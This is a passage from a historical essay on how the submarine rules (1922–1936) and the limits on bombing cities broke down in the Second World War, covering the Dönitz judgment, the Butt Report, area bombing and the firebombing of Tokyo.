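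The hurry also proved less necessary than he had thought. The Russian Empire collapsed within about two months of the campaign's start, which relieved much of the pressure on Germany in the east. By then U-boat attacks had given the United States its reason to enter the war.

### Did Germany break a workable rule?

British measures had made the prize rules much more dangerous to follow. A U-boat captain who surfaced to give a warning might face a hidden gun, a false flag or a merchant ship steering straight at him. The American letter of January 1916 accepted much of Germany's complaint about this. Grey's moral distinction was also weaker than he made it sound. The blockade spared sailors, but the German health office later attributed 730,000 deaths in Germany to it.

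This defence fits 1915 better than 1917. The guns and ramming orders were already in place in late 1916, when U-boats were sinking 400,000 tons a month in a campaign that their own admiral called limited. Following the rule put U-boats at risk, and the risk was probably growing, since Holtzendorff expected more merchant ships to carry guns, but it was still possible. He considered a narrower response to the British measures, attacking armed steamers without warning and continuing to spare the rest, but rejected it because it would not sink enough ships or cause enough fear.

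Germany broke the rule in 1917 because it expected this to win the war, and British conduct had made that choice easier to justify. Britain could follow the rule more easily because its surface fleet could cut off German trade without sinking ships on sight. The legal scholar Julius Stone, whom Robertson quotes, thought it "quite idle" for powers with such fleets to expect weaker navies to give up the means they had. After 1918 the naval powers nevertheless restated the old rules and applied them to submarines.

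## The submarine rules of 1922–1936 and their failure in the Second World War

Britain went to the Washington naval conference of 1921–1922 hoping to abolish submarines. Lord Lee, the minister in charge of its navy, offered to scrap the whole British submarine fleet, which he called the largest in the world, if the other powers scrapped theirs. None agreed. Douglas reports in *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921* that France called the submarine an excellent defence for a country without many battleships, and that Italy and Japan also defended it as a defensive weapon. American officials were thinking about a war with Japan. Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the navy, wrote that submarines would be most valuable against the "two island empires", Britain and Japan.

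The delegates could not agree on how many submarines each country might keep either, so they could limit only how navies used them.

### Restoring the old rule, 1922–1936

Elihu Root, an American delegate, proposed the resolutions that became the *Treaty relating to the Use of Submarines and Noxious Gases in Warfare* (1922). The United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan declared that submarines had to follow the prize rules in all circumstances. If a submarine could not capture a merchant ship under those rules, it had to let the ship go. If a sailor broke the rules, even under orders, any country could try him as if he were a pirate. The five governments also recognised that submarines could not in practice attack trade without breaking the rules, and promised each other not to use them for that purpose.

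The treaty needed ratification by all five signatories, and France refused. lagen.nu's *Washington Treaty on Submarines and Noxious Gases, 1922* attributes the failure to doubts about the submarine provisions. The treaty's ban on poison gas therefore failed too.

Two American admirals had not expected the submarine rules to work. Within days of the conference, William Pratt wrote that the treaty "is made to be broken" and would lead to disregard for the law. William Sims thought that any nation facing defeat would use submarines to save itself, regardless of world opinion.

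The same powers tried again in the London Naval Treaty of 1930. Article 22 kept the central rule but dropped the threat of piracy trials and the promise not to attack trade. The article had no time limit, although the rest of the treaty was to expire at the end of 1936. But some signatories had never ratified the treaty, and all the signatories wanted as many countries as possible to accept the article, so they restated it on 6 November 1936 in a separate *Procès-Verbal*, usually called the London Submarine Protocol.

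The protocol's first rule requires submarines to treat merchant ships the same way surface warships must. The second forbids any warship to sink a merchant ship "without having first placed passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety", unless the ship persistently refuses to stop or actively resists a search. Lifeboats count as a place of safety only if the weather is good enough and land or another ship is near enough to save the people in them.

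Far more states accepted this rule than had accepted the balloon ban, and it had no end date or general participation clause. Eleven governments signed it, and the UK Government's *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare*, the official list of parties, shows that 37 more had joined by January 1939. Germany joined seventeen days after the signing. Robertson writes that Romania was the only country in the Second World War that had not joined, but China is also missing from the list.

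Some states were also willing to enforce the rule. After attacks on neutral merchant ships during the Spanish Civil War, nine governments agreed at Nyon, Switzerland, in September 1937 that their forces would counter-attack submarines that broke the protocol and destroy them if possible. None of the nine was a party to the Spanish war, so they could enforce the rule without giving up a weapon they needed.

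### Rickover's prediction

In 1935 Hyman Rickover, an American naval officer who later led the development of nuclear submarines, predicted that navies would ignore Article 22. According to HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, a review of a book about the American decision, he thought so because the article protected armed and unarmed merchant ships equally. A single gun on a merchant ship posed little danger to a cruiser but could sink a surfaced submarine. The 1936 protocol repeated the article's wording and did not address the arming of merchant ships.

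Rickover was right that the rule would be ignored, but captains could have obeyed it by letting a ship pass when they could not safely stop it, as the 1922 treaty explicitly provided. But for a navy that depended on submarines to cut off its enemy's trade, this meant giving up most of the campaign. The rule therefore restricted Germany much more than Britain, as it had in the previous war.

### From the *Athenia* to the total blockade, 1939–1940

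Germany began the war with orders to follow the rule. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, later testified that their prize regulations came almost word for word from the protocol. But on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, *U-30* torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* without warning, killing more than a hundred people. The captain apparently mistook it for an armed warship. Germany denied responsibility and later accused Winston Churchill, then in charge of the British navy, of arranging the sinking.

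The sinking violated German orders, so it was not yet a collapse of the norm. But the British government did not know those orders and concluded that Germany had resumed unrestricted submarine warfare.

Germany then removed the limits in stages. The Nuremberg Tribunal, the Allied court that tried German leaders after the war, described most of these stages in its judgment on Dönitz.

| Date | German order or announcement | Ground |
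|---|---|---|
| September 1939 | Attack ships that sail in convoy, refuse to stop or use their radio on sighting a submarine | Germany's own reading of the rules |
| 21 September 1939 | Attack all ships, including neutrals, sailing without lights at night in the English Channel | None stated in the judgment |
| 17 October 1939 | Attack all enemy merchant ships without warning | British ships were armed, reported U-boats by radio and attacked them on sight |
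| 24 November 1939 | Warning that neutral ships near Britain and France could no longer count on being safe | Frequent fights there between U-boats and armed merchant ships |
| January 1940 | Attack Greek ships around the British Isles, then all ships in certain areas, then most ships near enemy coasts | None stated in the judgment |
| 17 August 1940 | Total blockade of the British Isles, with neutral ships liable to sinking without warning | Retaliation for the British blockade of Germany |

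In 1938 the Admiralty, the British navy's headquarters, prepared a handbook that provided for arming merchant ships. Soon after the war began, Britain armed them, put many into convoys with armed escorts, and told them to report U-boats by radio. On 1 October 1939 it announced that it had ordered them to ram U-boats if possible. These measures gave Germany a strong argument that British merchant ships were taking part in the fighting.

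That argument did not cover neutral ships, which Britain had not armed. The order of 18 January 1940 allowed U-boats to sink ships without warning wherever Germany could pretend that mines had sunk them, but it exempted American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ships, evidently because Germany did not want those countries as enemies. The order cannot have been a lawful reprisal, because a reprisal has to be public and Germany was hiding what it did. The German navy also wanted to do more than answer British measures. The *Report by the C. in C. of the Navy to the Fuehrer* set the aim of "the complete strangulation of the enemy".

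In 1915 and 1916, American protests twice made Germany restore at least part of the prize rules. In the Second World War, US law kept American ships out of the waters around Britain, so U-boats could attack there with much less risk of killing Americans. Holwitt (2009) argues in *Execute Against Japan* that this law and the lack of any rule against arming merchant ships removed obstacles to the German campaign.

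### The American order of 7 December 1941

The United States went to war in 1917 over unrestricted submarine warfare, and its leaders condemned the practice for the next two decades. But the country began its own unrestricted campaign against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Holwitt, a submarine officer and historian, traced the decision to a small group of naval officers, chiefly Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the navy, and his war planner, Richmond Kelly Turner.

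Their reason was that Japan could not fight without imports. Holland, in *The US Decision to Conduct Unrestricted Submarine Warfare*, quotes a panel of American submarine officers who wrote in 1919 that cutting Japan's sea routes was the quickest way to defeat it. The planning of the year before Pearl Harbor went through these steps:

1. In December 1940 a new war plan let fleet commanders declare areas closed to merchant ships. They could capture ships that entered, but not sink them.
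2. In February 1941 Stark told Admiral Thomas Hart, who commanded the fleet in the Philippines, that he could assume Japan's military controlled all merchant shipping in those areas.
3. In March the Naval War College recommended unrestricted submarine and air warfare against Japan. The General Board, the navy's senior advisory body, rejected the idea, but Stark kept the paper and had it sent to Hart.
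4. By September Stark and Turner had decided to begin as soon as war broke out, without waiting for a Japanese violation that would let them call it retaliation.
5. On 27 November Stark told Hart that he would give the authorisation immediately once war began.

Stark sent the order at 5:52 p.m. Washington time on 7 December, about four and a half hours after the attack started: "Execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare." Holwitt believes Hart had issued his own order more than three hours earlier, but HistoryNet's reviewer checked the message form and the fleet's war diary and found that Hart acted after Stark's order arrived.

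Stark did not ask the State Department. He knew it would never consent, according to Wisecup's (2010) review of *Execute Against Japan*. Holwitt also found no document showing that the officers had discussed the plan with the navy secretary, Frank Knox, or with President Franklin Roosevelt, and he concludes that they made a policy decision that belonged to civilians. HistoryNet's reviewer doubts that Roosevelt was unaware of the plan, because Roosevelt followed small details of naval business and liked to be able to deny things. Stark also met him briefly before sending the order. The lack of documents is therefore weak evidence that Roosevelt did not know, but the navy plainly kept the decision from the department most likely to object.

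Japan had broken the rule first, when it sank an unarmed American merchant ship, the *Cynthia Olson*, within minutes of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The officers in Washington probably did not know this when they issued their orders, and they had decided what to do months before. Holwitt thinks Germany's conduct in the Atlantic had made such a campaign seem more acceptable, but he attributes the decision to the need to cut off Japan's supplies.

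Rickover's point about guns still mattered. Because merchant ships might be armed, the navy's published pre-war instructions barred submarines from even trying to stop and search a merchant ship sailing alone. They could attack ships in convoy without warning, but Japan did not organise convoys systematically until March 1944. Under the old rules, American submarines would have had to leave most Japanese merchant ships alone for more than two years.

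### The campaign against Japanese shipping

American crews were not ready for the campaign. They had trained under Article 22, and many officers thought an enemy could hunt them down as pirates if they torpedoed merchant ships without warning. Their torpedoes often ran too deep, exploded early or failed to explode, and the navy did not fix the main faults until October 1943.

Even so, American submarines sank 180 ships in 1942, 335 in 1943 and 603 in 1944. By the end of the war, they had sunk 1,113 Japanese merchant ships totalling nearly 4.8 million tons. Japan started the war with about 6.3 million tons of merchant shipping and ended it with 700,000 tons still usable. Almost no oil from Southeast Asia was reaching Japan by early 1945. The Japanese cabinet told parliament after the surrender that "the greatest cause of defeat was the loss of shipping."

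The same losses starved soldiers and civilians. Hunger and related illness became the main cause of death among Japanese troops overseas, and officials in Osaka advised people to eat acorns, grasshoppers and sawdust. Nobody knows how many people died as a result. Japan's merchant fleet had 122,000 sailors, and 27,000 of them were killed.

This was roughly the result that Holtzendorff had promised Germany in 1917. Holwitt attributes the difference partly to Japan's inability to replace lost ships and its neglect of convoys, and partly to the other ways the United States was attacking Japan. Germany had depended much more heavily on its submarines.

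The navy had no narrower rule to replace the old one. In late 1943 Slade Cutter, a submarine captain, sank three small fishing boats in three days, with no survivors, and was disgusted. When he asked his commander, Admiral Charles Lockwood, what to do about such boats, Lockwood told him to let his conscience be his guide. Cutter stopped attacking them, but other captains continued.

In January 1943 another captain, Dudley Morton, sank the transport *Buyo Maru* and then ordered his crew to fire on the survivors and their boats. He reasoned that soldiers who reached the shore would kill Americans. Many of the men in the water were Indian prisoners of war whom Japan had captured at Singapore. In all, 195 Indians and 87 Japanese died in the sinking or afterwards from gunfire, fighting or drowning. The navy never censured Morton.

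The written rule did not change during the war. When the navy reissued its instructions on the law of war at sea in April 1944, they still required submarine captains to obey Article 22.

### The judgment on Dönitz

Dönitz took command of the whole German navy in 1943 and succeeded Hitler as head of state in May 1945. At Nuremberg the prosecution charged him, among other things, with waging submarine warfare in violation of the protocol. The tribunal ruled differently on different parts of this charge.

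The Nuremberg tribunal refused to convict Admiral Karl Dönitz for attacks on armed British merchant ships, because Britain had armed them, escorted them and made them part of its naval warning system. But it held that he had broken the 1936 protocol by ordering U-boats to sink neutral ships without warning in declared zones. Both sides had used such zones in the First World War, and the governments that wrote the protocol knew this but made no exception for them.

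The Nuremberg Tribunal also found that Dönitz had broken the protocol by ordering crews not to rescue survivors. His defence argued that a submarine's safety came first and that aircraft had made rescue impossible. The judges replied that a captain who could not rescue the people on a merchant ship was not allowed to sink it, and should let it "pass harmless before his periscope". They found too little proof that he had deliberately ordered the killing of survivors, but thought two of his orders ambiguous enough to deserve "the strongest censure".

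The defence lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, had meanwhile sent written questions to Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the American fleet in the Pacific. Harbin's *Sinking the "Fellowship of the Sea"* reports that Kranzbühler got the idea from a small book about the Pacific war he found in an American library, and that the American judge Francis Biddle insisted on admitting the answers. Nimitz said that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare from its first day in the war, and that its submarines generally did not rescue enemy survivors if doing so would put the submarine in undue extra danger or keep it from its mission.

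The tribunal cited Nimitz's answers and a British order of May 1940 to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. Because of these and other facts, it based Dönitz's ten-year prison sentence on its other findings against him, not on his breaches of submarine law.

Harbin concludes that Nimitz had shown the law to be impractical and that breaking it had become "an unpunishable offense". The second conclusion fairly describes what happened, but the judges did not accept that the rule was impractical. They applied it strictly and found Dönitz in breach. Allied conduct affected his punishment but not the finding of guilt.

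### The rule's standing since 1945

Lawyers disagreed about whether the protocol was still law after the judgment. Alex Kerr, an American navy lawyer, wrote in 1955 that it was "defunct". Robertson argued the following year that the finding of guilt proved it was still law. He also pointed out that both sides had defended their sinkings as reprisals or claimed that the enemy's merchant ships had become part of its armed forces. They would have needed neither excuse if the rule had no longer applied.

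Robertson has the better legal argument. No treaty has replaced the protocol, and the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade's *Proces-Verbale relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare* still lists it as in force. But nobody has tested whether it would restrain a large navy at war. When Robertson wrote, no country had used submarines against merchant shipping in any war since 1945. Iran and Iraq attacked merchant ships by other means in the 1980s and largely ignored the protocol's rules.

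The law has also moved towards wartime practice. In 1994 a group of legal and naval experts published the San Remo Manual, a non-binding restatement of the law of war at sea. It keeps the protocol's rule but allows attacks without warning on enemy merchant ships that sail in convoy or carry weapons able to damage a warship. This is close to what Rickover had wanted, and it fits Percy and Sandholtz's view that states were modifying the norm.

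The U.S. Navy's handbook goes further, relaxing a submarine's duties in several cases, including when the enemy has made its merchant shipping part of its war effort and following the protocol would put the submarine in imminent danger or prevent it from completing its mission. In a long war between major powers, most encounters would probably meet that test. The tribunal had rejected a very similar argument when Dönitz's defence used it to excuse the failure to rescue survivors.

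A paper published by the Naval Submarine League considers whether American submarines would be allowed to sink Chinese merchant ships in a war over Taiwan. It concludes that the American interpretation of the law would permit this, but the rules of engagement, the government's orders on when its forces may fire, probably would not. Those orders would then be the main protection for Chinese crews, and the government could change them as quickly as Stark changed the Navy's in 1941.

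## The bombing of cities, 1922–1945

The Washington conference that wrote the first of the new submarine rules also appointed a commission to study the law of air warfare. The commission drafted detailed rules, but governments never turned them into a treaty. When war began in September 1939, Britain and Germany shared only one written rule on bombing towns, the 1907 ban on attacking undefended places. Even so, for the first eight months neither country set out to bomb the other's cities.

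### The draft air rules of 1922–1923

Delegations from the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands met at The Hague from December 1922 to February 1923. Lawyers led the delegations, and military officers served as technical advisers. The delegations dropped the distinction between defended and undefended towns, which made little sense for aircraft, and based their draft rules for bombing on what a crew was trying to hit.

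The Commission of Jurists' *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War* (1923), which cover aircraft as well as radio, forbid bombing meant to terrorise civilians, to injure non-combatants or to destroy private property of no military character. Article 24 then sets out what a crew may attack:

- The target must be a military objective, meaning that its destruction would give an obvious military advantage. The article lists what qualifies: military forces, works and depots, important and well-known arms factories, and transport lines in military use.
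- Away from the land fighting, a crew must not bomb even a listed target if it could hit it only by bombing civilians indiscriminately.
- Close to the land fighting, a crew may bomb a town if the troops there are important enough to justify the danger to civilians.

A state that broke these rules would have to pay compensation.

The delegates argued hardest over the second of these points. The Netherlands and Japan wanted to ban all bombing of towns away from the battlefield. Italy would have allowed attacks on military targets there only if no civilian was hurt. The United States proposed to allow them whenever the target was important enough to justify the danger. The final text was a compromise that left the crew or its commander to decide when an attack became indiscriminate. The commission did not propose a complete ban because it thought no country would give up so powerful a weapon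 without being sure its enemies would do the same.

Eleven years later the U.S. Naval Institute (1934) called the rules the best thinking so far on the subject, but the governments that had drafted them still had not ratified them. Delegates to the world disarmament conference that opened in 1932 also discussed abolishing bombing altogether. Britain offered a draft that would have banned bombing "except for police purposes in certain outlying regions", but the conference broke up without agreement.

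### Colonies, Spain and China

Those outlying regions were mostly British colonies and protectorates. British aircraft had bombed Kabul and Jalalabad in 1919. In October 1922, two months before the Hague talks began, Britain formally adopted "air control" in Iraq, policing the country with aircraft instead of large garrisons. France had bombed rebels in Morocco before the First World War. The lawyers and officers who wrote about the draft rules in British and American journals drew their examples almost entirely from raids on European cities. Elbridge Colby, an American army officer, argued in 1927 that the laws of war did not have to apply to peoples he considered uncivilised.

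The governments that negotiated over bombing in the 1920s kept bombing towns and villages throughout the negotiations. They did not regard this as breaking a norm, because they did not think the norm protected the people they were bombing.

In the 1930s, bombing reached people whom European governments found harder to overlook. German and Italian aircraft fighting for General Franco bombed Guernica and Barcelona during the Spanish Civil War. Japan bombed Chinese cities from 1937, although it had argued in 1923 for one of the strictest versions of the draft rules. In September 1937 the United States told Japan that general bombing of a large area with a large civilian population was contrary to law and humanity.

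The League of Nations condemned the bombing in China that month. A year later, on a British proposal, its Assembly adopted three principles. Hansard (1939), the record of the British Parliament, gives them as follows:

1. The intentional bombing of civilian populations is illegal.
2. Targets must be legitimate military objectives, and crews must be able to identify them.
3. Crews must attack in such a way that they do not bomb nearby civilians through negligence.

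The Assembly called these principles a basis for future regulations but had no means of enforcing them. The Spectator's *The Bombing of Civilians* (1938) said the proposal had "little more than a melancholy academic interest". It argued that such an agreement would be worth something only if air forces could follow it in practice and governments trusted each other to keep it. In March 1939 a member of Parliament asked when the resolution would take effect. R. A. Butler, answering for the government, said practical steps were under consideration.

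China got very little from the League. China's delegate, Wellington Koo, asked members to stop supplying Japan with the means for air warfare, and China requested a committee to investigate the raids. The Assembly replied that the League's Council could consider such appeals. A British committee did investigate raids in Spain, but Franco had almost won the war by January 1939. The newspaper report *League Resolutions* says the Council concluded that month that some raids had struck civilians intentionally or negligently.

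In 1938, less than a year before Germany bombed Warsaw, Poland's delegate said that he could accept general rules but not even an indirect condemnation of any particular situation.

### Roosevelt's appeal and the bombing of Warsaw

On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, Roosevelt (1939) asked Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Poland to declare publicly that they would never bomb civilian populations or unfortified cities from the air. He made the promise conditional on all their opponents keeping the same rule.

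All the main replies were favourable. France answered the same day, in a note that the American ambassador, Bullitt (1939), forwarded to Washington. France had ordered its forces to bomb only strictly military objectives, but it reserved the right to act as it saw fit if the enemy did not observe the same limits. Two days later the British government (1939) sent Washington a joint declaration with France that repeated this promise and reservation. The two governments also promised to obey the submarine protocol of 1936 and the 1925 ban on using poison gas. Of the three promises, only the one about gas lasted until the end of the war.

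A press telegram of 2 September, *Air Bombing*, reported that Hitler agreed to make the declaration and had already restricted his air force to military objectives. The day before, he had told the German parliament that an enemy who took advantage of this restriction would get an answer that would "deprive him of hearing and sight".

Britain's orders to its commanders were stricter than its public promise. The orders, which the British government gave to the Americans on 12 September, banned attacks on factories and said the limits went further than international law required. Commanders could not relax these limits without further orders, even to retaliate for indiscriminate German bombing. The orders also called it "clearly illegal" to bomb a populated area in the hope of hitting a target the crew could not precisely locate.

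This policy was for "the outset of the war", and the government could change it when it wanted to. Britain had good military reasons for it as well as legal and moral ones. Its bomber force was small, and it feared losing an early exchange of raids with Germany.

Poland had no such protection. A British minister later told Parliament that German aircraft had bombed Warsaw six times on 1 September (Hansard, 1943). By the middle of the month, Hitler's headquarters had announced that Germany would use every available means to break resistance in Poland's open cities, according to Kirk (1939), the American chargé d'affaires in Berlin. As justification, it said that Germany had spared these cities only on condition that the enemy did not turn them into war zones, but that Polish authorities were now calling on their people to resist and Warsaw had summoned its inhabitants to fight as irregulars.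 It said the Polish government would bear the blame.

Germany was in effect calling Warsaw a defended city, though the statement did not use those words. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1939) took it as Germany's real answer to Roosevelt. In *Message to the President of Poland on Bombing of Civilians*, Roosevelt said the reports had deeply shocked him and asked the belligerents to renew their orders against bombing civilians.

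German aircraft bombed Warsaw heavily on 25 September, and the city surrendered within days. Germany could argue that the 1907 rule allowed this, because a large Polish army was holding the city against a siege. Even the draft rules of 1923 would have allowed some bombing there. But the declared aim was to show the inhabitants that resistance was futile. That came very close to bombing to terrorise them, which the draft rules forbade everywhere.

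Britain and France had reserved the right to respond if Germany broke the limits, but they did not bomb German cities even after Germany destroyed much of Warsaw.

### From restraint to the Blitz

For the rest of the winter, British and German bombers mostly attacked warships and naval bases, and British aircraft dropped leaflets over German cities. Small breaches did not lead to larger ones. In March 1940, for example, a German raid on the fleet at Scapa Flow killed a civilian in Orkney. Britain replied by bombing a seaplane base on the German island of Sylt, and neither side escalated further.

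This changed when Germany attacked in the west.

| Date in 1940 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 May | Germany invades France, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. German crews bomb the German city of Freiburg by mistake, killing 57 people, and Germany blames the Allies |
| 11–12 May | British bombers attack roads and railways at Mönchengladbach, in western Germany |
| 14 May | German bombers destroy the centre of Rotterdam, killing roughly 850 people |
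| 15 May | The British cabinet approves attacks east of the Rhine, and 99 bombers set out for the Ruhr and nearby areas that night |
| 24–25 August | German crews drop bombs on central London, apparently by mistake |
| 25–26 August | British bombers attack Berlin |
| 4 September | Hitler threatens in a speech to wipe out British cities |
| 7 September | Germany begins mass raids on London |

Dutch troops were holding part of Rotterdam against the German army. The German commander threatened to destroy the city unless they surrendered, and talks were under way when the bombers arrived. One group saw the signal to turn back, but the other did not and bombed the city. The Netherlands surrendered after Germany threatened to do the same to Utrecht. Allied newspapers reported 30,000 dead, about 35 times the actual number.

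Belgium tried to avoid a similar attack by declaring that Brussels was unfortified and had no troops except police. Hull, the American secretary of state, forwarded an appeal from Roosevelt that reminded Hitler of his order of the previous September and asked him to spare the city.

The British cabinet discussed bombing the Ruhr for several days before approving the attacks on 15 May. German tanks had broken through in France, and ministers hoped that raids on oil plants and railways would draw German aircraft away from the battle. Crews still had orders to aim at military targets, but they flew at night and could rarely see what they were hitting. Factories and railway yards often stood among houses, and some of the bombs killed civilians.

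Germany waited more than three months before retaliating with a campaign against British cities. In a directive of 1 August, Hitler reserved for himself the decision to order terror attacks as reprisals. He had hoped that Britain would make peace, and his air force was trying to defeat the British fighter force before an invasion. This restraint was limited, since German raids on ports, airfields and factories killed about a thousand British civilians in August alone.

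On the night of 24 August 1940, German crews looking for oil tanks and other targets near the Thames bombed central London. Churchill had Berlin bombed the following night. The raid did little damage, but British bombers returned several times and killed people in the city. On 4 September Hitler told a Berlin audience that if the British attacked German cities on a large scale, Germany would erase theirs. Three days later about 350 German bombers attacked London's docks and the crowded districts around them, killing more than 400 people. This campaign, the Blitz, lasted until May 1941 and killed over 40,000 civilians.

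### Was the breakdown an accident?

According to a popular account, Britain and Germany both wanted to avoid bombing each other's cities, but began doing so after a few lost German crews bombed London on 24 August 1940. In this version, Churchill thought the bombing was deliberate and retaliated against Berlin, which infuriated Hitler.

The British historian Richard Overy puts much more weight on May. In *The Bombing War* (2013), he argues that Britain decided to bomb Germany because of the crisis in France, not in retaliation for Rotterdam or any other German raid. British aircraft attacked Mönchengladbach before Germany bombed Rotterdam, which supports his argument. J. M. Spaight, a former Air Ministry official, made a similar point in 1944, when he wrote with pride that Britain had bombed targets on the German mainland before Germany bombed targets on the British mainland.

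Hitler would probably have bombed London that autumn even without the accident. By early September, German commanders believed that Britain was running out of fighters and that a great attack on London would force it to send up the last of them. They had also always expected to strike London shortly before an invasion, which they were planning for later that month. The Berlin raids gave Hitler a public reason to attack and may have moved the date forward.

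However, Overy's argument does not make Britain solely responsible for the breakdown. Germany had already bombed Warsaw and Rotterdam, and the British raids of May were aimed at oil and railways. The governments were also abandoning several limits, one after another. Britain began bombing the German interior in May, and each side began bombing the other's capital in August and September. Neither step was yet an official decision to target a city's inhabitants, which the League's first principle forbade.

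The mistaken bombing of London mattered because both governments were by then willing to escalate. Earlier, they had let the civilian's death in Orkney pass with a small reprisal, and Germany had not treated the first British raids on the Ruhr as a reason to attack London. Legro argues that each country's military culture shaped which incidents it chose to treat as violations.

### The Butt Report and area bombing

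British bomber crews reported in 1940 and 1941 that they had found and hit their targets. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had a civil servant, David Butt, check these reports against more than 600 photographs that bombers had taken as they released their bombs on 100 raids in June and July 1941. Butt counted how many of the aircraft whose crews claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it.

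| Conditions | Share of attacking aircraft within five miles |
|---|---|
| All targets | One in three |
| French ports | Two in three |
| The Ruhr | One in ten |
| Full moon | Two in five |
| New moon | One in fifteen |

A circle with a radius of five miles covers nearly 79 square miles, more than three times the area of Manhattan. These figures also left out the third of crews who had not claimed to reach the target. With those crews included, only about one bomber in five had come within five miles of the target.

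After the report, the government had three options. It could stop attacking targets that its crews couldn't find, as its own 1939 instructions and the draft Hague rules required. It could restrict the bombers to moonlit nights and places near the coast, though this would do little damage to Germany. Or it could attack cities, which were large enough for inaccurate crews to hit.

On 14 February 1942 the Air Ministry ordered Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. This was area bombing, which targets a whole built-up district instead of a particular military target within it. The next day Charles Portal, the head of the air force, asked his staff to make sure Bomber Command understood that the aiming points were to be built-up areas, not dockyards or aircraft factories. The order also took advantage of Gee, a new radio navigation system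 that could guide crews to a city more reliably than to a factory.

Britain's norm against bombing civilians collapsed at this point, because killing or driving out a city's inhabitants had become ordinary policy. In late July 1943, British raids on Hamburg started a firestorm, and the attacks on the city that summer killed about 37,000 people.

According to Scharre and Lamberth, states at first kept to limits on bombing, but abandoned them because war showed how hard they were to follow. The Butt Report is good evidence for this, but the British had begun to move towards area bombing before they read it. In December 1940, a month after German bombers burned the centre of Coventry, Britain sent 134 aircraft to Mannheim with orders to aim at the middle of the city. In July 1941, while crews were still taking the photographs Butt would analyse, a new directive named civilian morale as a target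 alongside railways.

The difficulty of finding targets also cannot explain the decision alone, because Britain could have kept its bombers at home, just as a navy whose submarines could not safely stop ships could have let the ships pass. Britain was unwilling to stop bombing because, after the fall of France, it had almost no other way to attack Germany itself, and from June 1941 it also wanted to show the Soviet Union that it was fighting. Once the government had decided that the bombing must continue, inaccuracy determined what form it took.

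British ministers kept telling the public that the raids were aimed at industry and other military objectives. In 1943 Arthur Harris, who had led Bomber Command since February 1942, asked the Air Ministry to say openly that the aim was to destroy German cities and kill German workers, but the ministry refused.

### American precision bombing

American officers had once openly defended attacks on civilians. Goddard and Larkin (2023), in *'The most humane of all weapons'*, examined 79 newspaper and law-journal articles from 1922 to 1935 and found moral arguments about air power almost equally divided between the view that aircraft must spare civilians and the view that bombing them was more humane. Supporters of bombing civilians argued that it would end a war quickly or deter anyone from starting one. The best known of them was Billy Mitchell, who had commanded American air units in the First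 World War.

The air officers changed their argument in the 1930s. Instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School in Alabama developed a plan to defeat an enemy by destroying a few targets its whole economy depended on, such as oil plants, power grids and transport hubs. The B-17 bomber and the Norden bombsight, which the navy had developed for attacking ships, made the plan look feasible. It would also give the airmen a mission of their own that the army and navy would find harder to condemn as barbaric.

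Many of them cared more about results than about civilians. Major Harold George told a federal commission in 1934 that industry was a better target than the population because bombing it would achieve more, not for humanitarian reasons. Others seem to have been sincerely concerned about civilians, including Haywood Hansell, who said in a lecture that breaking an enemy's will did not mean "the indiscriminate bombing of women and children".

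Goddard and Larkin conclude that political scientists who study norms usually get the order of events backwards. They argue that the air force first adopted precision bombing and then borrowed its critics' moral language to defend it, rather than adopting it because a norm against killing civilians had grown stronger. This defence settled the argument in favour of sparing civilians, but the meaning of the norm changed. Raids were now judged by whether the air force had followed a procedure for aiming at military targets, rather than by how many civilians had died.

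The procedure could be very destructive. In 1941 an American air commander calculated that hitting a canal's locks nine times would take more than 120 bombers and over a thousand bombs, which meant that fewer than one bomb in a hundred would hit the locks. In Europe, crews later used radar to bomb through cloud. Officers regarded this as still aiming at military targets, but the radar worked best on large targets such as railway yards, which were often beside housing.

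American commanders nevertheless resisted joining the British campaign against cities. Carl Spaatz, who led the American bombers in Europe, suspected the British of wanting his force to share the blame for attacks on morale. Another senior commander, Ira Eaker, warned in early 1945 against letting history convict them of "throwing the strategic bomber at the man on the street". Goddard and Larkin point out that daylight bombing brought heavy losses. Of 291 bombers sent on one raid to Schweinfurt, Germany shot down or damaged 198, and in April 1944 the Americans lost 422 heavy bombers, almost a quarter of the force.

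These losses are weaker evidence for the norm than Goddard and Larkin suggest, because the commanders also believed that daylight attacks on industry were the fastest way to win. The letters are stronger evidence, because Spaatz and Eaker had little reason to worry privately about their reputation unless they thought Americans would one day judge them by the norm.

Goddard and Larkin estimate that British and American bombing killed about 600,000 people in Germany, while Overy's estimate is closer to 350,000.

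### Tokyo, March 1945

Hansell commanded the first raids on Tokyo by B-29 long-range bombers from the Mariana Islands, and he tried to fight as he had taught. On 24 November 1944 he sent 111 B-29s against an aircraft-engine factory on the edge of the city, but only 24 bombed it. Cloud usually hid the target, and the winds at 30,000 feet were too strong for crews to aim properly. Further raids did little better. In January 1945 the air force replaced Hansell with Curtis LeMay.

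LeMay at first had no more success with the same methods. He then ordered his crews to fly at night, at between about 5,000 and 9,000 feet, with most of the bombers' guns removed so that they could carry more incendiary bombs. They would aim at a district of Tokyo rather than at factories. The district, which planners had marked out, measured roughly three miles by four, was full of wooden houses and was one of the most densely populated places in the world.

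On the night of 9–10 March 1945, 334 American B-29 bombers took off for Tokyo, and 279 of them dropped about 1,665 tons of incendiary bombs on the city. The fires burned nearly 16 square miles and left about a million people homeless. The police counted almost 84,000 dead, but Goddard and Larkin put the number at 100,000. The Americans lost 14 aircraft.

Within ten days LeMay's force had also burned large parts of Nagoya, Osaka and Kobe. It went on to attack more than fifty smaller cities. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a government study, estimated that air attacks killed 333,000 people in Japan, including in Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

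The air force announced, without saying that it had changed its rules, that the object was "not to bomb indiscriminately civilian populations" but to destroy industrial and strategic targets concentrated in the four cities. American newspapers repeated the claim, which had some basis because many families in the burned district made parts for war factories in small workshops. Goddard and Larkin's argument predicts the air force's behaviour, because officers could describe a raid that killed tens of thousands of civilians as an attack on industry.

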